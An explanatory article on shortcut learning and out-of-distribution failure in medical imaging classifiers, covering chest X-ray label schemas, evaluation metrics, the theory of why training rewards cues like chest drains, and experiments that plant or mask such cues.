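# Shortcut learning and out-of-distribution failure in medical imaging classifiers

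## How a medical image classifier is trained, labelled and scored

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. In medical imaging, the standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many training images of collapsed lungs also show the drain, so a program can score well by detecting the tube but then miss untreated patients. Such a program tends to fail on out-of-distribution images, which are images that differ from its training data.

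A medical image classifier can also fail without using a shortcut. Most classifiers report on a fixed list of findings, and some patients have findings that are not on it. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, but its own chest X-ray benchmark has labels for only 45.

### One X-ray and fourteen labels

*A Rare but Lethal Emergency* (Bakhshi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a 71-year-old woman who came to hospital with chest pain after vomiting. Her chest X-ray showed fluid between the lung and the chest wall (pleural effusion). It also showed abnormal air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) and in the central compartment of the chest, which holds the heart and oesophagus (pneumomediastinum). Pleural effusion has many causes, but its combination with the air made her doctors suspect a torn oesophagus.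 A CT scan and then surgery confirmed a tear of 3 to 3.5 cm.

No classifier read her film, but we can easily work out what one could have reported. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 observations: twelve pathologies, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". A fixed list of observations that a dataset records as present or absent is called a label schema. The CheXpert schema includes pleural effusion but neither form of misplaced air. The nearest entry, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), refers to air in a different place, between the lung and the chest wall.

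A classifier trained on CheXpert would turn the woman's film into 14 probabilities. If it worked well, the probability would be high for effusion and low for "No Finding", and the film would count as a success in a test on those labels. The classifier would have no output for the air. The air might raise another score, perhaps the one for pneumothorax, but a doctor looking at the scores could not tell that this had happened.

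### Where the labels come from

Labelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand costs too much, so Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that extracts labels from radiologists' existing reports. The program searches the summary of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up. It classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain), then merges the mentions into one value per observation. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank. In one sample report that mentions old rib fractures and mild degenerative changes in the spine, the program records the fractures but drops the spinal changes because the schema has no entry for them.

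Blank labels usually become negatives before training, so a zero can mean that the radiologist looked for a finding and saw nothing, or only that the report did not mention it. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition with a 30-entry schema, warns that an image with 30 zeros is not a confirmed normal, because it may show an abnormality outside the schema. The "No Finding" label has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues point out that under a 14-entry schema it meant that none of those findings was present, so when the schema grew to 26 entries, an image with the old label could show one of the twelve new abnormalities. They replaced the label with "Normal", which they reserved for reports of no cardiopulmonary disease or abnormality.

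Expert readers can instead label the images directly. For the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set, five radiologists looked at each image without its report, and the majority vote became the label. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared these labels with those another radiologist assigned to the same studies from the report summaries alone. They found poor agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.43 depending on how they counted uncertain labels. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

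Some of the disagreement came from what each group could see. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers marked an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Reports from intensive care, where patients have repeated films, often omit an enlarged heart that has not changed. In 65 studies, the report label was positive for an effusion but the image readers' label was negative. The radiologist who wrote the report had earlier films and could describe an effusion as "decreased", while readers with a single film judged that there was too little fluid to count. Image labels are the fairer test of a program that also receives only the image, but they are noisy too. When Dong and colleagues built a small test set from a second hospital's images, two radiologists using the same definitions disagreed on 53 of 159 candidates.

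A label can also come from outside the image. A pathologist examines a biopsy or surgical specimen, and the diagnosis becomes the label for the earlier scan. This establishes whether the disease was present without relying on anyone's reading of the scan. But only patients whose doctors were worried enough to take tissue have such a label, and the tissue result does not identify which part of the image, if any, shows the disease. Any label, whatever its source, may also cover subgroups that the labelling scheme does not record (hidden strata), and a classifier can perform better on some of these than on others.

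### What the model puts out

The CheXpert models are multi-label classifiers: they give each finding its own score, and any number of scores can be high at once. Training lowers a penalty that adds up over the schema. In the simplest version, which skips uncertain labels, the penalty for one image is

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where the sum runs over the observations, y is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent, and p is the model's probability for that observation. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing. Air in the mediastinum adds no term to the sum.

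A forced-choice classifier divides a total probability of one among its classes. *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022) benchmarks classifiers of this kind. It keeps only images with a single label, which excludes those labelled with several findings, because most of the methods it tests assume one class per image. If a film's only abnormality is not among the listed classes, the classifier still divides the whole probability among them.

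Vision-language models take an image and a text, usually a question, and answer in words. No fixed list limits the findings they can mention, but testers often impose one by asking a yes-or-no question about each finding. Some models instead measure how well an image matches a written disease name. They need a list of findings, but the user can supply a new one at test time. Entrants in the competition that Dong and colleagues ran used such models for diseases without training labels.

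### How the scores work

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax and that a classifier flags 135 of the 1,000.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.85. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 0.30. It is low because negatives are so common that even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Plain accuracy is 0.895. A program that never flagged anyone would have a higher plain accuracy, 0.95, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level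 of chance.

All these figures depend on the threshold score above which the classifier flags an image. AUC and average precision depend only on the order of the scores. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each positive case, counting down from the highest score. If four images rank as positive, negative, positive, negative, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The precision is 1/1 at the first positive case and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

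Researchers disagree about whether to trust AUC or average precision when positives are rare. Lin and colleagues rank competitors by average precision because they think an abundance of negatives can heavily inflate AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling AUC misleading. AUC measures how well the scores separate sick from healthy and is not meant to measure usefulness. By contrast, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, ignores true negatives and changes with disease prevalence.

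Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of positives, which is 0.05 in the table above. In the competition that Dong and colleagues report, the best entry averaged 0.585 over the 30 labelled findings and 0.432 over six findings without training labels. The test for those six included a set of 79 images that each showed at least one of them, so random scores would average at least one in six on that set. The 30 labelled findings include some very rare ones, for which random scores would give an average precision close to zero. The gap between 0.585 and 0.432 therefore does not cleanly measure how much harder the unlabelled findings were.

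Accuracy averaged over several findings can also hide poor performance on one of them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five small open models yes-or-no questions about seven findings, using equal numbers of positive and negative images. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had the highest overall accuracy, at 0.698. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, its sensitivity was 0.947 and its specificity was 0.317, meaning that it caught nearly every case but also flagged about two-thirds of the images without atelectasis.

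### Shortcuts and three kinds of change

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on such a test set but fail on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on a random test set but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. No random split could have exposed this shortcut, because position and shape gave the same answers throughout the original data.

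Their medical example is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the film, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Writers on medical imaging, such as Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) in *ShortKit-ML*, often use "shortcut" for the feature instead of the rule. In that sense, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

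Classifiers have plenty of opportunity to learn chest drains as a shortcut for pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa used two models to check for drains in 150 images labelled as pneumothorax from ChestX-ray14, a large public dataset. One model flagged drains in 54.0% of the images and the other in 52.7%. The true share is uncertain because these figures rely on the models' outputs.

"Out-of-distribution" can refer to different changes in the data. One is a new source of images, such as another hospital or scanner, as in the pneumonia example. Another is a new mix of patients. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used CheXpert images in which pleural effusion was correlated with one sex during training and with the other at test. The hospital and the disease stayed the same, but for a model that had used the patient's sex as a cue,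 that cue would now be wrong more often than right.

The remaining change is a new finding. Even a model free of shortcuts is likely to fail here, because it was never trained to report that finding. The finding may be unlabelled, meaning it appears in the training images but not in the labelling schema, or unseen, meaning it appears in neither. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained separate models for the two situations in *CheXseen*. Changes can also occur together. The 79 images in the competition test came from a different source and showed findings without training labels, so a low score on them has at least two possible causes.

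### Labelled, nameable, and nameable by the model

Clinicians may have an agreed term for a finding that a classifier cannot report because the term is not on its schema. Pleural effusion has an agreed term and is on the CheXpert schema, so a CheXpert classifier can report it. Shi and colleagues noted in 2021 that pneumomediastinum was missing from all the commonly used chest X-ray databases. Radiologists had been using the word in their reports all along, so its absence was a decision about the datasets. The 2022 long-tailed benchmark added it as a label after a search of the reports behind two of those databases. Such decisions keep changing. The 30-entry schema of 2026 includes subcutaneous emphysema but not pneumomediastinum, so a classifier trained on it could report the air under the woman's skin but not the air around her oesophagus.

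A vision-language model can write "pneumomediastinum" even if the label schema omits the term, but it may still fail to apply it correctly. Kale and Bajwa found this problem with pneumothorax, which is on the schema and has a universally understood name. In all 432 positive cases, two of the models they tested, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, fluently described the signs of a collapsed lung and then denied that they were present. A representation probe, a simple test of whether a model's internal activations contain particular information, could still recover the finding. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 19 of the 432, while Lingshu, a medical model built on the smaller Qwen, found 67%.

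Expert readers can agree on a label without agreeing on a more specific name for the finding. One report that Jain and colleagues reproduce describes an opacity at the base of the left lung that could be atelectasis or consolidation. Every reader could tick "Lung opacity" on the CheXpert schema, but they might well not agree on the narrower term. A case is nameable if independent expert readers use the same established term for its deciding finding, and unnameable if they can see the finding or point to it but do not share a term. For example, one reader might call a patch of lung texture scarring, another might call it prominent markings, and a third might circle it without comment. If no schema entry covers the patch, a fixed-list classifier has no output for it. A vision-language model could try to describe it, though *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that such models are worse at matching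 points between ordinary photographs when the points have no name.

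## Why training on labels rewards shortcuts, in theory

Training adjusts a classifier to make its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The loss it minimises depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so it doesn't matter why a feature occurs with a label. Training therefore treats a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung in the same way as it treats the appearance of the lung itself.

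### The training objective and the chest drain

For a single finding, a classifier that outputs probability p receives a penalty of −log p on an image with the label and −log(1 − p) on an image without it, and training lowers the average penalty over all the images. If the classifier cannot tell a group of images apart, it gives them all the same p. When a share q of the group has the label, the group's average penalty is −[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ], which is lowest when p = q. The ideal output for an image x is thus the share of positives among images that look like x to the classifier, written P(Y = 1 | X = x). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes predictive modelling on medical images in general as estimating this conditional probability. Any feature that splits the images into groups with different shares of positives can lower the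 penalty, whether it is a sign of the disease, a result of treatment or a trace of the scanner.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and that a chest drain is visible in 80% of those 50 images and 2% of the others.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Share with pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| No drain | 10 | 931 | 1% |

A classifier with no information about the images would minimize its average penalty by giving every image a probability of 0.05, for an average of 0.199 (using natural logarithms). A classifier that uses only the presence of a drain would output 0.68 for images with a drain and 0.01 for those without, which would cut the average penalty by more than half, to 0.092.

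If this classifier flags every image with a drain and no others, its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and its specificity is 931/950, or 98%. The AUC is the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The positive scores higher when it has a drain and the negative does not, which happens in 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of pairs. Another 21.2% of pairs tie, so the AUC is 0.784 + 0.106 = 0.89.

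When the same classifier is tested only on untreated patients, against the same negatives, its sensitivity is zero because none of these patients has a drain. They tie with 98% of the negatives and score lower than the other 2%, so the AUC is 0.49. The overall AUC is still 0.89 because untreated patients are only a fifth of the positives and the AUC for treated patients is 0.99. The assumption that 80% of positives were treated is higher than the estimate of about 54% that Kale and Bajwa obtained for ChestX-ray14. At 54%, the overall AUC would drop to 0.76, but the AUC for untreated patients would still be 0.49.

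A classifier should still use the drain even if it can also detect signs in the lungs. Suppose that a faint line at the edge of the lung is 30 times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without, and that this ratio is the same among patients with a drain and patients without one. Multiplying the odds in the table by 30 gives a probability of 98% for a patient with the line and a drain, and 24% for a patient with the line and no drain. A threshold of 50% would detect a pneumothorax in the treated patient and miss one in the untreated patient, although their lungs look the same. These probabilities are correct for the population that supplied the images, so training has not failed, but they become wrong when the classifier is used on patients whom nobody has treated yet.

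### Three causal diagrams

Simple causal diagrams explain how such features come to predict a label, and when they will stop doing so. An arrow means "causes".

| Feature | How it is connected to the disease | Where the connection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | disease → treatment → drain in the image | Patients not yet treated |
| Scanner or hospital marks | disease ← patient mix ← hospital → scanner → look of the image | Hospitals with another patient mix |
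| Signs of age or sex | disease ← age or sex → anatomy in the image | Populations in which the disease is distributed differently |

The drain results from a doctor's decision about the disease. The scanner and the disease have no effect on each other, but both depend on the hospital. Müller and Berens draw a general version of this diagram, in which a confounder influences the disease label and a second attribute, which both affect the image.

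Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give a formal condition for a dataset in which group features bring no such reward. They divide the image into X_Z, the structures that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reveal which group a patient belongs to. The groups may be demographic, or may be places that use different scanners. Their "no-bias" criterion, for the patients selected into the dataset, is

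P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Under this condition, someone who already knows the disease features learns nothing more about the label from the group features. The same condition can be tested for a drain, and the example fails it, because the same lung edge gives a 98% probability of a positive label with a drain and 24% without one.

Jones and colleagues trace violations to differences between groups in how common the disease is, how it looks, or what criteria annotators apply. The way care is organised can affect how the disease looks. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the disease will look more advanced in their scans, and a model can lower its training loss by recognising the region's scanner and adjusting its predictions.

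Group features are sometimes legitimate evidence. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier may be right to use age inferred from a brain scan. In a skin-cancer dataset, by contrast, race may predict the biopsy result only because some patients had less access to a dermatology clinic. Jones and colleagues point out that these two situations can look identical in the data, so no analysis of the images and labels alone can identify a shortcut. Identifying one also requires knowing how the patients came to be in the dataset and which of its patterns will persist where the classifier is used.

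The source of the label also matters. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would not have changed a biopsy result, but it would have changed a contour that a radiologist drew on the scan. Labels from radiology reports are hard to classify this way, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the film. The image may then lack some of the information behind the label, so any trace of the doctor's reasoning in the image helps a classifier predict the label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. Since the doctors may have used information that was not in the picture, the best possible classifier on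 those data would have to use the ink.

### Why the easier feature tends to win

Suppose instead that the appearance of the lungs always determines the label. The drain then adds no information, and the ideal classifier ignores it. Training can still produce a classifier that depends on the drain, because training proceeds in small steps and some features are easier to learn than others.

At each training step, an image influences the classifier in proportion to its remaining error. For a positive image with predicted probability p, the slope of the penalty with respect to the raw score (the number that the classifier converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. This size is 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.02 if the drain has already raised p to 0.98. The classifier can then learn little from the lung edge in that image. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect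 gradient starvation and analysed it for features that differ in frequency, where the most common features in a class slow the learning of the rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) proves that when training links two features and one is stronger, strengthening it further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters, though the paper's experiments go beyond these conditions. This starvation can also help if the dominant feature is equally reliable in new data, because neglecting the other features keeps the network from fitting accidental patterns.

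A related idea, simplicity bias, is that networks tend to rely on features that separate the classes with a simpler boundary. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in that boundary. A feature with low values for one class and high values for the other needs one piece, while a feature with one class in the middle and the other on both sides needs two. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data containing one feature of each kind, comes to rely almost entirely on the one-piece feature, even though either feature alone would classify every example correctly. The weights on the two-piece feature barely move from their random starting values.

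Shah and colleagues ran experiments with larger networks and images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always over a car and a one always over a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures didn't change the outputs, although one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. In another artificial dataset, a simple feature could classify only 95% of cases correctly, while several complex ones could classify all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy. Shah and colleagues built these datasets to contain a sharp contrast in simplicity and only conjecture that the same holds for natural data, where a shortcut such as a chest drain is not necessarily "simple" in their sense.

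A model can fit the patients whom the shortcut gets wrong without learning the disease, even though these patients strongly influence its training. In the drain example, they are the ten untreated patients, whose probabilities are near zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with artificial examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is ten times larger and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but it did worse than chance, with accuracy below 40%, on new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

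This happens because the penalty keeps falling as the scores become more extreme. Among all the rules that separate the training data, training therefore drifts towards the one that uses the smallest total weight to keep every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Some examples can end up much further away than others. Because the shortcut has large values, a small weight on it is enough to keep about 900 of the examples at the required distance. The model in effect memorised the other 100 or so by giving weight to whatever noise happened to distinguish them. New examples of this kind have different noise, so accuracy on them was about 30%.

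Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut gets more weight than the true feature if it fails on less than a tenth of the training data, there are enough noise features, and the shortcut's values are large enough. The drain meets the first condition, since it fails on 29 of the 1,000 images above, but the theorem covers linear models, and it is unclear how to measure the "size" of a drain on an X-ray in its terms. They also show that in a similar setting with more examples than features, a rule that keeps every example at the same distance from the boundary uses only the true feature. The choice of penalty, as well as the composition of the data, can therefore lead a model to use a shortcut.

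### Equal test scores, different classifiers

In the drain example, the shortcut improves the test score, so doing well on the test conflicts with reading the lungs. D'Amour and colleagues describe another situation, in which several rules do equally well, as position and shape did for the stars and moons. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many equally good classifiers that follow different rules. Which one it returns depends on choices unrelated to medicine, such as the random numbers used to start training.

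If the data alone forced a shortcut on the classifier, otherwise identical training runs with different random starting values should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten AUCs were close together on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but significantly more spread out on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. For two of the models, the relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

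A similar experiment with ten skin-condition models gave weaker evidence. The models' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic for only one of the four types with reported tests, type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

They also prove that two networks with one layer of random features can have the same error on ordinary data, yet a small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one of them, can triple its error and barely affect the other. An ordinary test score therefore cannot rule out such a weakness. The proof assumes a simplified network of unlimited size and an adversarial shift. A change of hospital is not designed to cause errors, so the threefold increase does not predict how much error would rise in clinical use.

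### What the objective does with an unlabelled finding

All of this can happen even when the schema includes every finding. The same formula also gives the consequences when a finding is missing.

Suppose some training images show air in the mediastinum, as the X-ray of the woman with the torn oesophagus did, and the schema has no entry for it. If an image shows nothing else, each listed abnormality has a label of zero, and the penalty is −Σ log(1 − p), summed over the scores p for those abnormalities. Training pushes all these scores down, so the classifier learns to give this abnormality the same scores as a healthy chest. The low scores are correct for every listed abnormality, but they will mislead a doctor who reads them as reassurance.

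Patients with an unlabelled finding often have a labelled one too. Suppose mediastinal air has no label of its own, but 30% of the training images that show it are labelled as pneumothorax. Other things being equal, the ideal pneumothorax score for such an image would be 0.30, and mediastinal air would work as a shortcut to the pneumothorax label. A high score could alert a doctor to the image but misidentify the abnormality.

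If no training image shows a particular finding, no term in the penalty depends directly on how the classifier scores images that show it. Two classifiers with exactly the same penalty can therefore give such an image quite different scores, depending on how each network extends its rule beyond the training data. This is a clear case of underspecification. The image may score low for every listed disease, or high for the one it most resembles.

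A forced-choice classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, even when an image fits none of its classes. The classifier converts raw scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k) by the sum of all the exponentials. Only the differences between the scores affect the result, so for three diseases, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 and raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 both give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% (with rounding). A film that matches all three diseases poorly can therefore receive as confident a diagnosis as a film that matches one of them well.

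When vision-language models learn from reports, the training loss penalizes errors on each word instead of each finding. A finding that no label schema includes still affects training if radiologists mention it. The argument about predictive features applies to the words of a report as it does to labels. If reports of pneumothorax usually accompany images that show chest drains, the drain helps the model predict the word "pneumothorax".

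### Limits on detecting novel inputs

One remedy is to add a detector that recognises unfamiliar images and withholds a diagnosis for them. Some detectors treat an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Others use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which preserves their overall level. This value is 4.1 and 1.1 for the two sets of scores above, so it can separate films whose class probabilities are the same.

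*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any out-of-distribution detection method can have a general guarantee. The method trains only on known classes and is then tested on a mixture of known and novel inputs. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the method's error approaches the lowest error any available detector could achieve, for every combination of known and novel inputs under consideration. The paper proves that this is impossible, except in trivial cases, when those combinations are unrestricted.

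One reason out-of-distribution detectors fail is that a new disease can look the same as a familiar one on an X-ray. If the new disease sometimes produces a shadow identical to that of ordinary pneumonia, a detector that accepts images with this shadow will miss cases of the new disease, and one that rejects them will also reject images from patients with pneumonia. The better choice depends on how common the new disease is, and the training data contain no information about that.

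Detection is still hard without overlap, because any finite collection of images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap might be an unusual example of a known class or an example of a novel one. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for it to help much in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved corresponding limits for AUC, so choosing a better threshold would not by itself solve the problem.

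In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirmed that a lack of overlap between known and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the type of detector and with the amount of data allowed to vary from problem to problem. But detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates the two. In that case, their method accepts an input only if the training data rule out the possibility that it is novel. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the two do not overlap and the probability density of either varies smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because common benchmarks happen to have such properties.

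Images of new diseases may not differ much from the training images. A photograph of a cat is far from any chest X-ray, but an X-ray with a small unfamiliar shadow is almost identical to one without it, and may be closer to the training images than a normal film from another scanner. Fang and colleagues warn that novel inputs which resemble known ones may overlap with them, and they leave the theory of such cases open. A detector that works from the classifier's outputs can also miss new diseases because, as Shah and colleagues note, outputs that depend only on a simple feature do not change when anything else does. For example, a pneumothorax classifier that responded only to chest drains would give a film showing an unseen disease but no drain the same low score as any other film without a drain.

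These theorems concern findings that are absent from the training images. An unlabelled finding that appears in those images is part of the distribution the detector learns to accept, so even a perfect novelty detector would not flag the air in the mediastinum.

### What only measurement can settle

The theory gives reasons to expect shortcuts but doesn't predict how large their effects will be in clinical data. Its proofs rely on linear or very wide networks, artificial features and hand-picked distribution shifts, none of which are found in hospitals. Müller and Berens found that their models' reliance on shortcuts varied with the degree of confounding in the training data, so an estimate from one dataset may not hold for another. Results measured on patients with and without chest drains are more informative than the 0.49 calculated above, which describes a classifier that uses only the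 drain.

A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the network lacks the relevant information or has it but gives more weight to the shortcut. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias suggest that the network may never have learned the harder feature, but at least one classifier had learned it. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) raised a pneumothorax classifier's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that showed a drain without pneumothorax or pneumothorax without a drain, just by rescaling its outputs separately for patients with and without a drain.

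## Experiments that plant, mask or remove a misleading cue

An ordinary test score may not distinguish a classifier that relies on chest drains from one that relies on the lungs. Experimenters can tell the two apart by adding the cue to some images, hiding the part of the image that shows the disease, or selecting images so that the cue no longer predicts the label. If performance falls and nothing else has changed, the change to the cue must be responsible.

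### Planting a cue

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted cues in CheXpert X-rays and in skin-lesion images from the public ISIC 2017 collection. The X-ray task was to distinguish pneumothorax from "No Finding", with 2,914 training images split equally between the two. The cue was random noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, or a small square in a varying position. The noise imitated traces of a scanner, and the squares imitated hospital tags and treatment devices.

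In the most extreme version, every pneumothorax image in the training set had the cue and no other image did. The table gives the AUCs on two kinds of test images.

| Cue in the training images | Test with the cue equally common in both classes | Test without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Square, fixed position | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Square, varying position | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.75 |

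The last row is the control, which shows that a network could learn to detect the disease from the original images. The classifier trained with squares in varying positions had learned much of the same information, since its AUC was 0.70 on images without squares, but the squares outweighed that information when they were present. The classifier trained with noise was at chance on both tests, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about the lungs. Depending on the cue, a shortcut can therefore either outweigh the signs of disease or keep a network from learning them.

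Boland and colleagues also varied how closely the cue followed the label. When the link was perfect, the classifier trained on fixed squares detected every pneumothorax with a square and none without one, a sensitivity gap of 1.00. The gap fell to 0.91 when they weakened the link to 95%, to 0.74 at 85% and to 0.39 at 75%. It was 0.02 in the control.

Experimenters can also control a cue already in the images. Müller and Berens selected CheXpert images so that pleural effusion matched one sex in 95% of the training data. Their standard classifier had an AUC of 0.79 on both the original test set and one with no link between effusion and sex, but 0.46 when they reversed the link. In retinal scans, where the task was to detect deposits called drusen, they planted a cue by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. The AUC was 0.99 on unfiltered scans and 0.74 when the filter appeared mostly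 with the wrong label.

Planted cues may be more uniform than real ones. Boland and colleagues' squares all look alike, whereas chest drains differ in shape and position and may be partly hidden. The AUC of 0.49 is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier's performance would drop in a hospital. But in Müller and Berens's experiments, reversing the link with the patient's sex did more harm than reversing the link with the artificial filter, even though the networks identified the filter more accurately. This is likely because effusion was also harder to detect than drusen, so sex was still an easy cue by comparison. Müller and Berens defend the 95% link as realistic, citing a COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive images came from one source and the negatives from other hospitals.

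### Hiding the disease

Masking experiments remove the visible disease and measure how much performance remains. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 X-rays from the public PadChest dataset and lung outlines drawn by a program. They made five versions of each X-ray: the full image, two with the lungs blacked out (either along their outline or with a larger rectangle around them), and two showing only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. They trained separate models on each version to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion.

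Blacking out the rectangle removes much of the chest, but models trained and tested on those images still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding, with the lowest score for pneumonia. For effusion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 across the five versions. Sourget and colleagues also predicted the findings using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. This gave an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the edges of the images contained more information than those three facts.

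The models trained on full images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near or below chance. The models may still have been using signs of disease, because cutting along the lung's outline removes the heart and may remove an effusion, which lies outside the lung. Performance recovered when Sourget and colleagues widened the visible area around the lungs, which is consistent with the models using real signs at the lung's edge. This explains the pneumonia results less well, because pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance as they enlarged the mask over the lungs, until the mask covered the whole image.

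A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 of the images. The images with the lungs hidden included 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The models were therefore using information that a trained reader could not, though some of it could be a real effect of disease too subtle for a person to notice. The resident also found the full images difficult to read without knowing the beam's direction, which changes how large the heart looks.

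The information left after masking the lungs should be of little use on other datasets if it is specific to PadChest. On 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14, the models trained with the lungs masked had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. But the ChestX-ray14 images were unmasked, so they differed from these models' training images in masking as well as in source. The models trained on full images had no such mismatch in masking, and their AUCs were still only 0.56 to 0.72.

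### Why masking missed the glaucoma shortcut

Sourget and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu dataset. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for the damage at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A warning sign is a central hollow, or cup, that is large relative to the disc. The disc's size alone is not a sign.

Models trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full photographs. Hiding the disc along its outline reduced the AUC to 0.58, and hiding a rectangle around the disc reduced it to 0.44. These are roughly the results to expect from models that examine the disc for signs of disease.

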